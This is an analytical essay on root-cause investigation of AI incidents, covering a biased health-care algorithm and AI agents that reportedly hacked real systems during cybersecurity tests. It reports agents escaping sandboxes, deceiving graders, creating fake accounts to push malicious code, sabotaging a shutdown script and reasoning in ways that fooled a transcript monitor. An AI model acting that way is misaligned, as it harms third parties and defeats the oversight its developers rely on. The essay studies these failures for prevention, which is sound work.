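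Walsh and Schulker, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, selected 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database in which an AI system had caused or nearly caused tangible harm. They sorted these into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage. These occurred mainly with mobile systems, usually because a system failed to keep a minimum distance from something. Other common losses affected people's freedom or their income and benefits. These occurred mainly with systems that support social, judicial or workplace decisions, and the usual hazards were imposing a sanction or withholding a benefit.

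Walsh and Schulker point out that none of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions behind them may be. This is a reason to borrow methods from other industries. But the seven losses are an incomplete list of what AI can do wrong, because the selection left out incidents without tangible harm or an imminent risk of it. The counts also describe outcomes and give little information about causes, which Walsh and Schulker investigated with a full CAST analysis of one incident.

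In this incident, American health systems used an algorithm to choose patients for an expensive programme of extra care that had few places. Developers trained the algorithm on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which they used as a stand-in for medical need. Hospitals automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. A later study found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.

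*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that structural inequalities lead Black patients in the United States to spend far less on health care for equivalent conditions. In a hypothetical case, two equally ill patients will have claims of $10,000 and $7,000 next year. An algorithm that predicts both amounts perfectly will still rank the second patient as less in need, so greater accuracy would not have solved the problem.

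In the first step of CAST, Walsh and Schulker name the loss as death or injury and the hazard as a failure to enrol high-risk patients. In their control structure, engineers train the algorithm and administrators approve or reject it. The algorithm enrols patients or refers them to doctors, who can enrol them too. The third step gives these findings:

| Controller | Responsibility | Contribution to the loss | Why |
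|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | The model was a black box, and they had no feedback on how well it worked in use. |
| Engineers | Create a model for distributing those resources | Chose the stand-in | They had limited awareness of the medical and social context, no better measure of need, and no feedback from use. |
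| Algorithm | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | It predicted future claims instead of future needs. |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the programme | Did not assign some of them | The algorithm made assignments automatically, and they trusted it. They also had a similar bias. |

The fourth step identifies three flaws in the control structure. The algorithm had a great deal of authority, since it could enrol patients without a doctor's involvement. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback about its decisions in practice. They also failed to pool their knowledge. The doctors and administrators did not understand how the model assigned scores, and the engineers did not know what the other two groups knew about patients.

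Walsh and Schulker make four recommendations:

- Include subject-matter experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the algorithm.
- Train the model to predict something other than claims, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
- Collect and publish anonymised results so that doctors, administrators and patients can see how decisions differ between groups.
- Explore other ways of dividing the work, for example by letting the algorithm advise doctors or audit their decisions.

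They add that the last of these would help only if doctors do not share the algorithm's bias. A doctor's review could also miss the patients most affected, since patients who scored below the 55th percentile would not get a referral.

The second and third recommendations could weaken each other. Walsh and Schulker suggest using the number of chronic conditions both as a new training target and as a check on who gets into the programme. If Black patients are less likely to receive a diagnosis for the same illness, the new model would underestimate their needs and the check would not reveal it. GPT-4o had a similar problem because OpenAI used users' ratings both to train the model and to judge the result. A safer check would use a measure that was not used in training.

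The reasons given for each controller's actions are also less certain than they look in a table. Walsh and Schulker report no interviews with the people involved, and attribute the engineers' choice partly to limited awareness of the social context. Kroll and colleagues, however, say that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not realise that their choice of target concealed it. If so, adding experts to the panel would help only if somebody asked them about the target.

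This case is easy for root-cause analysis because the training cause was a single choice, predicting costs, that the developers had documented. An investigator could read about it, explain why it would produce the disparity, and test the explanation by training the same algorithm on a different target and comparing which patients each version selects. The developers of a language model do not choose "flattery" or "probing infrastructure" as a target, so such behaviour may have a diffuse cause.

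### Training as a control loop

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and found that the same component can be a controlled process in one setting and a controller in another. This idea is needed to apply CAST to the Hugging Face intrusion. One of the three systems warns doctors about possible sepsis in premature babies. It is merely advisory while doctors are free to ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on its warnings.

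A language model changes roles in a similar way. During training it is the process that developers are trying to control, while in deployment it issues commands and controls other things. For the intrusion, the two loops look roughly like this:

| Part of the loop | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | OpenAI's developers | The agents |
| Controlled process | The model | The computers and services the agents could reach |
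| Control actions | Setting tasks and rewards; changing or stopping a run | Running commands |
| Feedback | Scores and transcripts | The results of those commands; other agents' messages |
| Process model | A high score means that the model did the task as intended. | A scorer will read the transcript and fail an agent that cheated. |

Both process models were flawed. In training, an agent that copied the software library it was supposed to recreate received a positive reward, so a good score did not always mean good behaviour. The developers knew in general that models can cheat, so the entry in the table simplifies what they believed. In deployment, many agents prepared to deceive a scorer that, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, did not exist. An agent's "process model" here means only the description of its surroundings in its written reasoning.

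The training loop helps to explain why OpenAI did not notice sooner what it was reinforcing. The people managing the runs received the scores, but a score doesn't show how an agent earned it. The transcripts did show this, and OpenAI later found the rewarded cheating in them. The developers therefore had the data, but they seem to have lacked a routine that turned it into a warning while they could still change the run.

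Developers can strongly influence a model while learning very little about the effects. Suppose that a training run produces a million transcripts, and that one in 1,000 shows an agent earning reward by going out of bounds. The learning algorithm then reinforces this behaviour about 1,000 times. If staff read 100 transcripts chosen at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing even one example.

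The deployment loop also had people above it, who could stop the evaluation. Their problem was different, because the responders of June 27 already had feedback about the agents' activity but let the run continue. An analyst using CAST would ask what they thought the activity meant and whether they had the authority to stop an important test. The recommendation would also differ, because more alerts would have added little to what they knew, whereas a rule agreed in advance could have removed the need for them to decide. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern does not prevent an accident unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. OpenAI's planned thresholds for intervening in training runs could work in this way if managers cannot easily waive them.

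### What happens inside the box

The diagram explains how a tendency to probe could grow without anyone correcting it, but not where the tendency came from. It may have come from rewarded shortcuts, from the training in collaboration and persistence, or from text about hacking in the pretraining data that later rewards made more influential. Each of these causes would produce the same diagram, with the same arrows between developers and model and the same lack of warning. The difference is inside the box marked "model", and investigators would need experiments such as ablations to find it.

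Rismani and colleagues limited their analysis to the development process for a related reason. Developers control a model's data and design, they write, but not what it learns. Their interviewees said they had little insight into what a model had learned and little control over it. Kroll and colleagues warn that treating a large model as a single component hides the many inputs and human decisions that went into it. An investigator can show some of these inputs by drawing separate arrows for pretraining data, human ratings and automatic rewards, but the arrows don't show how much each contributed.

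She may not always need to know the source of the probing. If transcripts show probing increasing during a run, a developer can stop the run regardless. A monitor that compares high scores with the methods used to earn them would also help against several kinds of cheating. The source matters more when the developer wants to resume. If persistence training was the main influence but the developer removes the rewarded shortcuts, the next model may behave in much the same way.

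The agents' relations with one another are also difficult to diagram. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that describing every interaction as control or feedback leaves out much of how collaboration and social influence work. The agents on the message board exchanged methods, but none had formal authority over the rest. An arrow from one agent to another could represent a suggestion, a request or a file that the second agent happened to find. The diagram is less suited to explaining how so many agents came to join the attack, but it can still show that OpenAI had no control over their exchange, which is probably more important for prevention.

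### Does the method transfer to AI?

Kroll and colleagues are sympathetic to STAMP. They argue that AI is less exceptional than many safety researchers assume, and that the AI industry has yet to learn the lessons of accidents in aviation and nuclear power. But they leave open whether STAMP will be as useful for AI as it has been in other fields, or whether it needs changes because developers often specify AI systems "inductively rather than procedurally". That is, a trained model derives its behaviour from examples or rewards rather than from steps that engineers write out.

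The distinction matters most in the third step of CAST, when the investigator has to explain why a controller acted as it did. She can interview a manager or read the code of a conventional program, but a trained model has no readable set of rules, and its written reasoning does not establish why it acted. She can therefore describe quite precisely what the agents did wrong and still only partly explain why. For the people around the model, the method should work as well as it does in a hospital or an airline.

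Existing trials on AI support the same conclusion but test only part of the question. Rismani and colleagues concluded that the steps of STPA apply to AI with some adaptations. They added a kind of scenario in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what a system can do faster than its safeguards change. The Hugging Face case fits this well, since the research model was still in training when agents first used the message board. However, the three systems they studied predicted sepsis, adjusted insulin doses and generated images, and none was an agent like those that broke into Hugging Face. They also used STPA to foresee harm, so they had no known accident to compare their findings with.

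In an earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing STPA, using a new surgical technique as the example, and then ten discussing it. Participants liked its structure, and some valued that it begins with the people who might suffer a loss. But they thought it would be hard to draw a control structure for a model itself, and several wondered how STPA would work for a system with no defined use or very many uses, such as a large language model.

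These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, so they are weak evidence about whether the method works. The worry about general-purpose systems is still valid for STPA, because an analyst looking ahead would have to imagine countless uses. It is less of a problem for CAST, because after an incident the use is known and an investigator can draw the control structure that existed that day. She faces the same difficulty, however, if she wants to know whether the same cause could do harm elsewhere.

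Kroll and colleagues also warn that a detailed model can inspire too much confidence. An analysis is valid only within the boundary chosen for it, and the more thorough it looks, the more easily people may take the whole system to be safe. They also discuss the older objection that every added control makes a system more complicated and may cause new accidents. Leveson's answer is to derive controls from an explicit model of the system and, where possible, to redesign the system so that the hazard cannot arise. Removing the shared package store from the agents' environment is closer to this kind of redesign than adding another monitor to watch it.

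### Reusing a model, and paying for one

Mylius suggests that a developer that has carried out STPA could begin a CAST investigation soon after a serious incident by reusing its control structure diagrams and list of unsafe control actions. The diagrams could also help responders who do not know the system well decide what to do in the first hours. This seems right for facts that take time to establish in an emergency, such as who can stop a run and who receives an alert.

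Reusing a diagram drawn before an accident is risky, however, because it contains the designers' assumptions, and the accident may have happened because one of them was false. OpenAI's package store was there to supply software, so a designer might well have drawn no arrow between one agent and another. An investigator who started from that diagram could take longer to recognise that agents were using the store as a message board. She should therefore compare each arrow with the logs and look for interactions that have no arrow. Many companies may not have a diagram to reuse yet, since Mylius found in 2025 that leading AI developers did not describe any systematic method of hazard analysis in their safety frameworks.

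Mylius expects the effort of adopting STPA to be manageable. His main example is a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a judgement about what would have happened, and the pilot concerned conventional software, whose workings engineers can inspect. Mylius recommends a trial on a real AI system with information from its developers.

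Practitioners in the 2022 interviews were more doubtful, mainly because product teams earned credit for launches and staff who assessed risks often lacked the authority to act on what they found. One product manager told Rismani and colleagues that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". These obstacles also apply to CAST, though a serious accident may make managers more willing to pay for it.

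Access is probably the harder limit for outsiders. For their 2024 study, Rismani and colleagues chose systems whose developers would work closely with them. The insulin case alone involved monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months. Wijk and colleagues had an agreement with OpenAI that excluded the training causes. They could reconstruct much of the agents' loop from transcripts, but not the developers' loop, because that requires knowing what staff saw during training and how they interpreted it.

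An outside investigator could still ask for some of this information without asking for the training data. She could ask what share of transcripts people reviewed during a training run, which changes in behaviour triggered an alert, who received the alert, and who could stop the run. A developer could answer in a few pages, and the answers would show whether it had any way to notice a trained disposition before deployment.

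## When the analysis stops at a deployment cause

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. In 1990 Rasmussen wrote that investigators tend to work backwards from an accident until they reach a familiar kind of trouble that they know how to correct. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a related habit of ending the search at the person or group closest to the accident who could have acted differently. Both stop rules depend on what the investigators already know.

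When a language model misbehaves, a deployment cause is often the first to fit Rasmussen's description of where an analysis stops. Engineers can read a system prompt, see what changed the day before and restore the old version within minutes. They can't find a diffuse training cause in a single line or fix it quickly. An investigator who finds a bad line in the prompt therefore has a familiar cause and an easy remedy before she has opened the training records.

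Time pressure also encourages analysts to stop at a deployment cause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began searching its security tests for break-ins on July 23, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It found three incidents by the next day and published an explanation on July 30. Nobody could have examined months of training in that week, and the organisations that Claude had attacked needed to know quickly. Stopping early does harm only if nobody continues the analysis later.

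Outside investigators often stop at a deployment cause because they run out of evidence. The Decoder reported that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data. Without such access, investigators will tend to identify a prompt as the cause.

A company may also have legal and commercial reasons to stop the analysis early. A faulty setting affects one product or one test, while a trained disposition may affect every customer who uses the model. A contractor may also share the blame for a faulty setting. Such motives are hard to prove, and a company can also stop at a setting because its evidence goes no further.

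### Two explanations from xAI

xAI gave two explanations of this kind for its chatbot Grok in 2025. In May, after Grok's remarks about an alleged "white genocide", the company said that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from altering them without review. This is a fairly convincing account. Developers train chatbots to follow their system prompts, so many other models would probably have obeyed the new instruction too. xAI did not explain why Grok applied it to conversations about other subjects.

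The explanation in July was less complete. Grok had praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in replies on the social network X. xAI attributed this to an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, which was active for 16 hours and restored old instructions. These included directions not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The company said the update was independent of the underlying language model.

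The update may well have been independent of the model, but the failure could still have depended on the model. The instructions called for bluntness and imitation, not praise of Hitler, so something else determined how far Grok would go in following them. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had written a few days earlier that Grok was too compliant with users and too easy to manipulate. Training could have produced that disposition or failed to prevent it. xAI could have tested how much the disposition mattered by giving the same instructions to an earlier version of Grok and to other companies' models, but its public explanation included no such comparison.

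### How Anthropic revised its explanation

Anthropic revised its first explanation six weeks later. All three incidents occurred in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. In these exercises, Claude had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it available.

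Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it identified the company as real.

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that models told they had no internet access could reasonably assume that what they found was a simulation. But it also thought Mythos 5 had gone to unacceptable lengths to publish the package, whatever the model believed, and promised more training to address such conduct.

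On September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had since tested those statements by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions.

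The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made more difference. A flat statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the original attack, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

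In its July account, Anthropic took some comfort from the research model's decision to stop, because this was its most recent model. But when researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. This supports Anthropic's warning, also made in July, against drawing firm conclusions from single incidents.

Anthropic's investigators first stopped at the misconfiguration. The company now calls it the "proximate cause" and treats the models' behaviour as a second failure. It faults the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing. The misconfiguration still passes the but-for test, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment.

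Anthropic's search of the training records did not identify a single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes across five models and did not become more common as training went on. It infers that training was not consistently rewarding them. This is reasonable, but a flat rate doesn't show where the tendency came from.

A rarer pattern looks more like the incident. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of computer tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that it was in a simulation during training, and this may have made it too quick to assume the same elsewhere.

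Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included a few tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as an impossible task that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the version without these tasks, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers this choice a mistake that "likely did contribute" to the model's unusual misalignment, and it supports this conclusion with a retraining experiment. It still does not fully understand why biased reasoning was so severe in Mythos 5.

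### An incident without the misconfiguration

A similar test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had meanwhile provided a rough check on the July explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), and that its actions affected real people and organisations. A misconfigured connection can't explain these runs, because AISI had enabled internet access on purpose. But AISI also ran the test without the usual cyber safeguards, so other deployment causes remain possible.

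Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the most serious run. After the intended methods failed, Mythos 5 found that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It mistook somebody else's project there for its target's and tried to add malicious code. When the volunteer in charge refused, the model created fake accounts that vouched for the code. He refused again, and the session ran out of time.

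Similar incidents have occurred elsewhere. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, mentions one involving Meta's Muse Spark model among the cases that exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. The Decoder reported that METR's study of internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes. These companies run different infrastructure, so even if each incident had its own faulty setting, a list of those settings would probably miss something the incidents have in common.

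METR agreed in September to investigate the incidents in Irregular's exercises, initially for eight weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reported that METR would have broad access to transcripts and employees. Two other METR publications from that autumn could be mistaken for the result of this investigation. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section using only the report itself. On November 5, METR published findings on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* described as separate from the incident investigation. Neither publication was meant to check the account of training above, which is therefore Anthropic's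 own.

### A two-by-two test

Investigators can often separate a deployment cause from a trained one with a simple experiment. Suppose that a company releases a new model and changes its system prompt in the same week, and that complaints follow. Engineers run both models with both prompts on the same tasks and count the failures. The rates here are invented:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
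| Old model | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| New model | 1% | 20% |

A new model deployed with a new prompt fails 20% of the time. Engineers restore the old prompt, and the failure rate drops to 1%. If they conclude that the prompt was the root cause and stop there, they will miss that the new model is still ten times as likely to fail as the old one, which failed only 0.1% of the time with the same prompt. Over a million uses, the new model would fail about 10,000 times, compared with about 1,000 for the old one.

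If the engineers had restored the old model and kept the new prompt, the rate would have dropped from 20% to 0.2%, an even larger improvement, and they would have blamed the model. Both conclusions pass the but-for test, so whichever component the engineers restore first will seem to be the cause.

Asking what share of the failures the prompt caused makes little sense. The failure rate rose by 19.9 percentage points. The new prompt alone adds 0.1 points to the old model's rate, and the new model alone adds 0.9 points. The other 18.9 points appear only when the two are combined. In the terms used earlier, the new model has a disposition that the new prompt triggers. The old prompt triggers it less often, and a prompt nobody has written yet might trigger it more often.

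A quick check after the repair could miss the remaining problem. If the new model fails 1% of the time, 100 test runs have about a 37% chance of showing no failures (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 1,000 runs of each model, engineers should expect about ten failures from the new model and one from the old, which is enough to suggest a difference. They also need to keep everything else the same. If the company also changed the tools that week, a full comparison has eight combinations to test instead of four.

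Replays of the AISI incident come close to a real example. Kumari reported that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. According to Infobae, when researchers kept Mythos 5 but added a warning to its notes before the attack began, saying that it might harm real people, the rate fell from 83% to 13%. Changing either the model or its notes would therefore have prevented most of the attacks. Running the other models with the warning would test the remaining combination and show whether any difference between the models remained.

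The timing of the change also mattered. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and stopped in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. An investigator who tested warnings only at this later point might have concluded that they were useless.

Comparisons between models have a similar weakness, because the result can depend on the situation. In the September replays, Anthropic found that its newer model, Claude Opus 5, declined to continue every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its PyPI plan, but almost never at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours. Neither result shows how safe Opus 5 is in general. Replays also put a model in the middle of another model's work, which is not how it would normally reach that point.

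A better result may not come from better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its cell in the table will show a lower failure rate than users would experience.

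### OpenAI's production harness

The same reasoning applies to a result in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It reported that the rate can drop more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT. In its preliminary experiments, the harness and prompt of Codex, its coding product, also reduced the rate to less than 1% of the baseline. The baseline used the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models.

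This is strong evidence that the setting matters, and a repair that works so well is worth taking seriously. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear which had the larger effect. The prompt seems likely to have contributed, since Codex's prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

But the experiment covers only one row of the two-by-two table. Suppose the research model compromised infrastructure in 30% of runs with the light prompt and 0.3% with the production set-up. If an older model's rate in the production set-up was also 0.3%, the research model's training would have added no measurable risk there. If the older model's rate was 0.003%, the research model would still compromise infrastructure 100 times as often under the best conditions OpenAI offers. OpenAI published neither the baseline rate nor a comparison with an older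 model, so its result is compatible with either case.

The distinction matters because a model does not always run in its developer's products. OpenAI uses research models with light prompts. Customers who use a model through an API may write their own prompt or, as Ezell and colleagues note, have none.

A prompt's effect may also weaken during a long task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its exercise immediately before its next action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The effect of OpenAI's system prompt might last longer, because a system prompt has a different role from a reminder sent in the middle of a conversation. Still, OpenAI's agents worked for a very long time on each task, so a test of the production prompt should last as long.

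OpenAI presented the harness as part of the answer and also plans to change training, including by adding examples of safe conduct to pretraining. An analyst who quoted only the 100-fold reduction would stop the analysis earlier than OpenAI did.

### Blaming the model too soon

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake of blaming a sinister disposition in the model when the instructions or the software were at fault. In a well-known case from 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of maths problems. It warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished and told them to allow this. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged the script. Many readers took this as a sign that the model wanted to preserve itself.

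Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined the experiment that July. They pointed out that the model had received conflicting instructions, since it could not both finish the problems and let the script shut it down. When they rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if this left problems unsolved, the resistance disappeared. The simplest explanation was that the original prompt had not made clear which instruction mattered more.

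Like OpenAI's harness experiment, this one changed the prompt and kept the model. It supports a stronger conclusion because a model with no concern for its own survival could have read the original prompt and decided to finish its work, so the experiment gave little reason to suppose a hidden motive. By contrast, no reasonable reading of an exercise on a simulated network includes creating fake people to deceive a volunteer.

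Ambiguity seems to explain the original o3 result well, but not every case of shutdown interference. Palisade later tested more models and reported that several sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to. An investigator therefore needs to repeat the clarified test on each model before applying the same explanation to it.

Ordinary software faults can look like changes in a model too. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of limiting the model or quietly replacing it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company traced the decline to three infrastructure faults. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

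A search for the cause in Claude's training would have wasted weeks. The symptoms differed between platforms, which made the faults hard to identify but was also a clue. If the same model behaves differently on two sets of servers, it makes sense to examine the servers first. Engineers can check for such a difference by sending identical requests to the model on each set. Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults promptly, and the company needed users' reports to find them.

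Two of the 2026 intrusions also had a deployment cause that an investigator looking only for recklessness could miss. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented it. It tried seven more times during the session, and in the meantime broke into a third party's machine.

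The internal research model had also lost its target, because the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. In one set of replays, Anthropic gave that model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed and promised not to penalise it for using the command. The model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Adding such a command is easy and would probably have prevented this attack. Its absence does not excuse the attacks, though, because a well-behaved model with no way to quit could simply have stopped acting.

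### When a deployment cause is enough

The analysis can stop at a deployment cause when correcting it returns the failure rate to an acceptable level, not just a lower one, and nothing suggests that the model is more prone to the failure than a comparable one. In the two-by-two table, the old and new models should fail about equally often with the old prompt. If both models had failed 0.1% of the time with the old prompt and 20% of the time with the new one, engineers could have restored the old prompt and closed the investigation, because the fault would have been in the new prompt rather than the new model.

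How many failures are acceptable depends on the harm. Ten times as many clumsy sentences may not justify a new training run, but ten times as many attacks on strangers' computers probably would. The number of test runs should also depend on the harm.

The analysis can stop at a deployment cause only if it is also possible to keep the faulty condition from returning. Anthropic could do this by correcting the servers that handled Claude's requests, because the fault lay in those servers. But although Anthropic can remove an ambiguous or impossible task from a test, it can't stop customers from setting others by accident. If a model reacts dangerously to impossible tasks, investigators should treat the particular task as the trigger and keep looking for the cause.

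Finally, a fix should not depend on the behaviour it is meant to contain. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the PyPI incident. This monitor reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch such behaviour. But an investigator who had recommended the older monitor as a deployment fix, without examining how the model reasoned, would have relied on a safeguard that the same biased reasoning could defeat.

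## Testing whether training caused the behaviour

Comparing an old model with a new one can show that the new model is more prone to a failure, but not which part of its training is responsible. A developer can look for the cause by searching training transcripts, comparing saved copies of the model, retraining it without a suspected influence, estimating which training examples shifted an output, or inspecting activity inside the model. Tests that change something and measure the result give much better evidence of a cause than tests that only observe what happened during training, but they are usually much more expensive.

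### Searching the training transcripts

During reinforcement learning, a developer can save a transcript of every attempt at a task, along with its reward. An investigator can then have a language model read the transcripts and mark those that show a particular behaviour. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed millions of transcripts from training and testing, using searches it had improved once it knew what to look for.

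A search can establish that a behaviour occurred and earned reward, but not that training encouraged it, because the algorithm typically favours attempts that score better than others. Suppose that agents make 10,000 attempts at solvable tasks and probe their surroundings in 1,000 of them. If 40% of the probing attempts succeed, the search will find 400 rewarded cases. But if 60% of the other attempts succeed, probing earns reward less often than honest work, and training should make it rarer. On tasks with no honest solution, probing may be the only behaviour that ever earns reward, and the same algorithm would encourage it strongly. The investigator therefore needs to compare attempts at the same task with and without the behaviour.

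The results also depend on how the search defines the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. When the behaviour is rare, most of the flagged transcripts can be false positives. If one transcript in 1,000 shows the behaviour and the search wrongly flags 1% of the rest, a search of a million transcripts will flag about 10,000 by mistake and at most 1,000 correctly. People have to read samples of both the flagged and unflagged transcripts before anyone relies on the count.

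Agents' written reasoning makes this kind of search much easier. OpenAI says its models were very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic grader. This could change if developers rewarded reasoning that looks innocent. A model might then learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning but still carry it out, and the search would wrongly suggest that its behaviour had improved.

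### Comparing checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. An investigator can give each checkpoint the same tasks in the same harness and see when the behaviour appears. If a model probes its surroundings in 1% of runs after pretraining, 1% after fine-tuning and 12% after reinforcement learning, she should look first at the reinforcement learning.

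Using the same tasks each time prevents a change in the tasks from being mistaken for a change in the agents. If a developer adds harder tasks halfway through a training run, and more of them are impossible, the training transcripts will show more probing in the second half even if the agents' tendency to probe hasn't changed. On a fixed set of tasks, the rate of probing would stay about the same.

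Even a careful comparison of checkpoints shows only a correlation over time, and any increase in the behaviour may partly reflect growing capability, as may the rise in probing that OpenAI reported. To test whether the suspected reward caused the increase, the investigator can continue training from the last checkpoint before it, once with that reward and once without.

### The goblins in GPT-5 models

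*Where the goblins came from* (2026) is OpenAI's most detailed public account of tracing a model's habit to its training. The company's models had begun to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which was harmless. OpenAI first saw this clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word in the check. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

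Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. It found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins appeared about 78 times as often per response with it as without it. Deployment alone could have explained this difference, because the personality's system prompt told the model to be playful with language. In that case, changing the prompt might have been enough to fix the problem.

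OpenAI suspected training because the habit had grown from one model to the next. It compared answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word. The comparison needed no retraining and is like the one suggested earlier for frank and flattering answers from GPT-4o.

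This leaves open what the reward signal was responding to. An answer that mentions a goblin may also be livelier in other ways, and the signal might have rewarded those. OpenAI could test this by replacing each goblin in the same answers with something dull and scoring them again. The test would take very little work and would show whether the word itself raised the score.

The Nerdy reward also couldn't directly explain why goblins appeared in ordinary conversations, since OpenAI had applied it only with the Nerdy prompt. The company therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without that prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. With invented rates, for example, a rise from 2% to 4% with the prompt would match a rise from 0.02% to 0.04% without it. OpenAI concluded that the style had spread to conversations without the prompt. It describes a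 loop in which the reward makes creatures more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become fine-tuning data, and training on them makes the model mention creatures even more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

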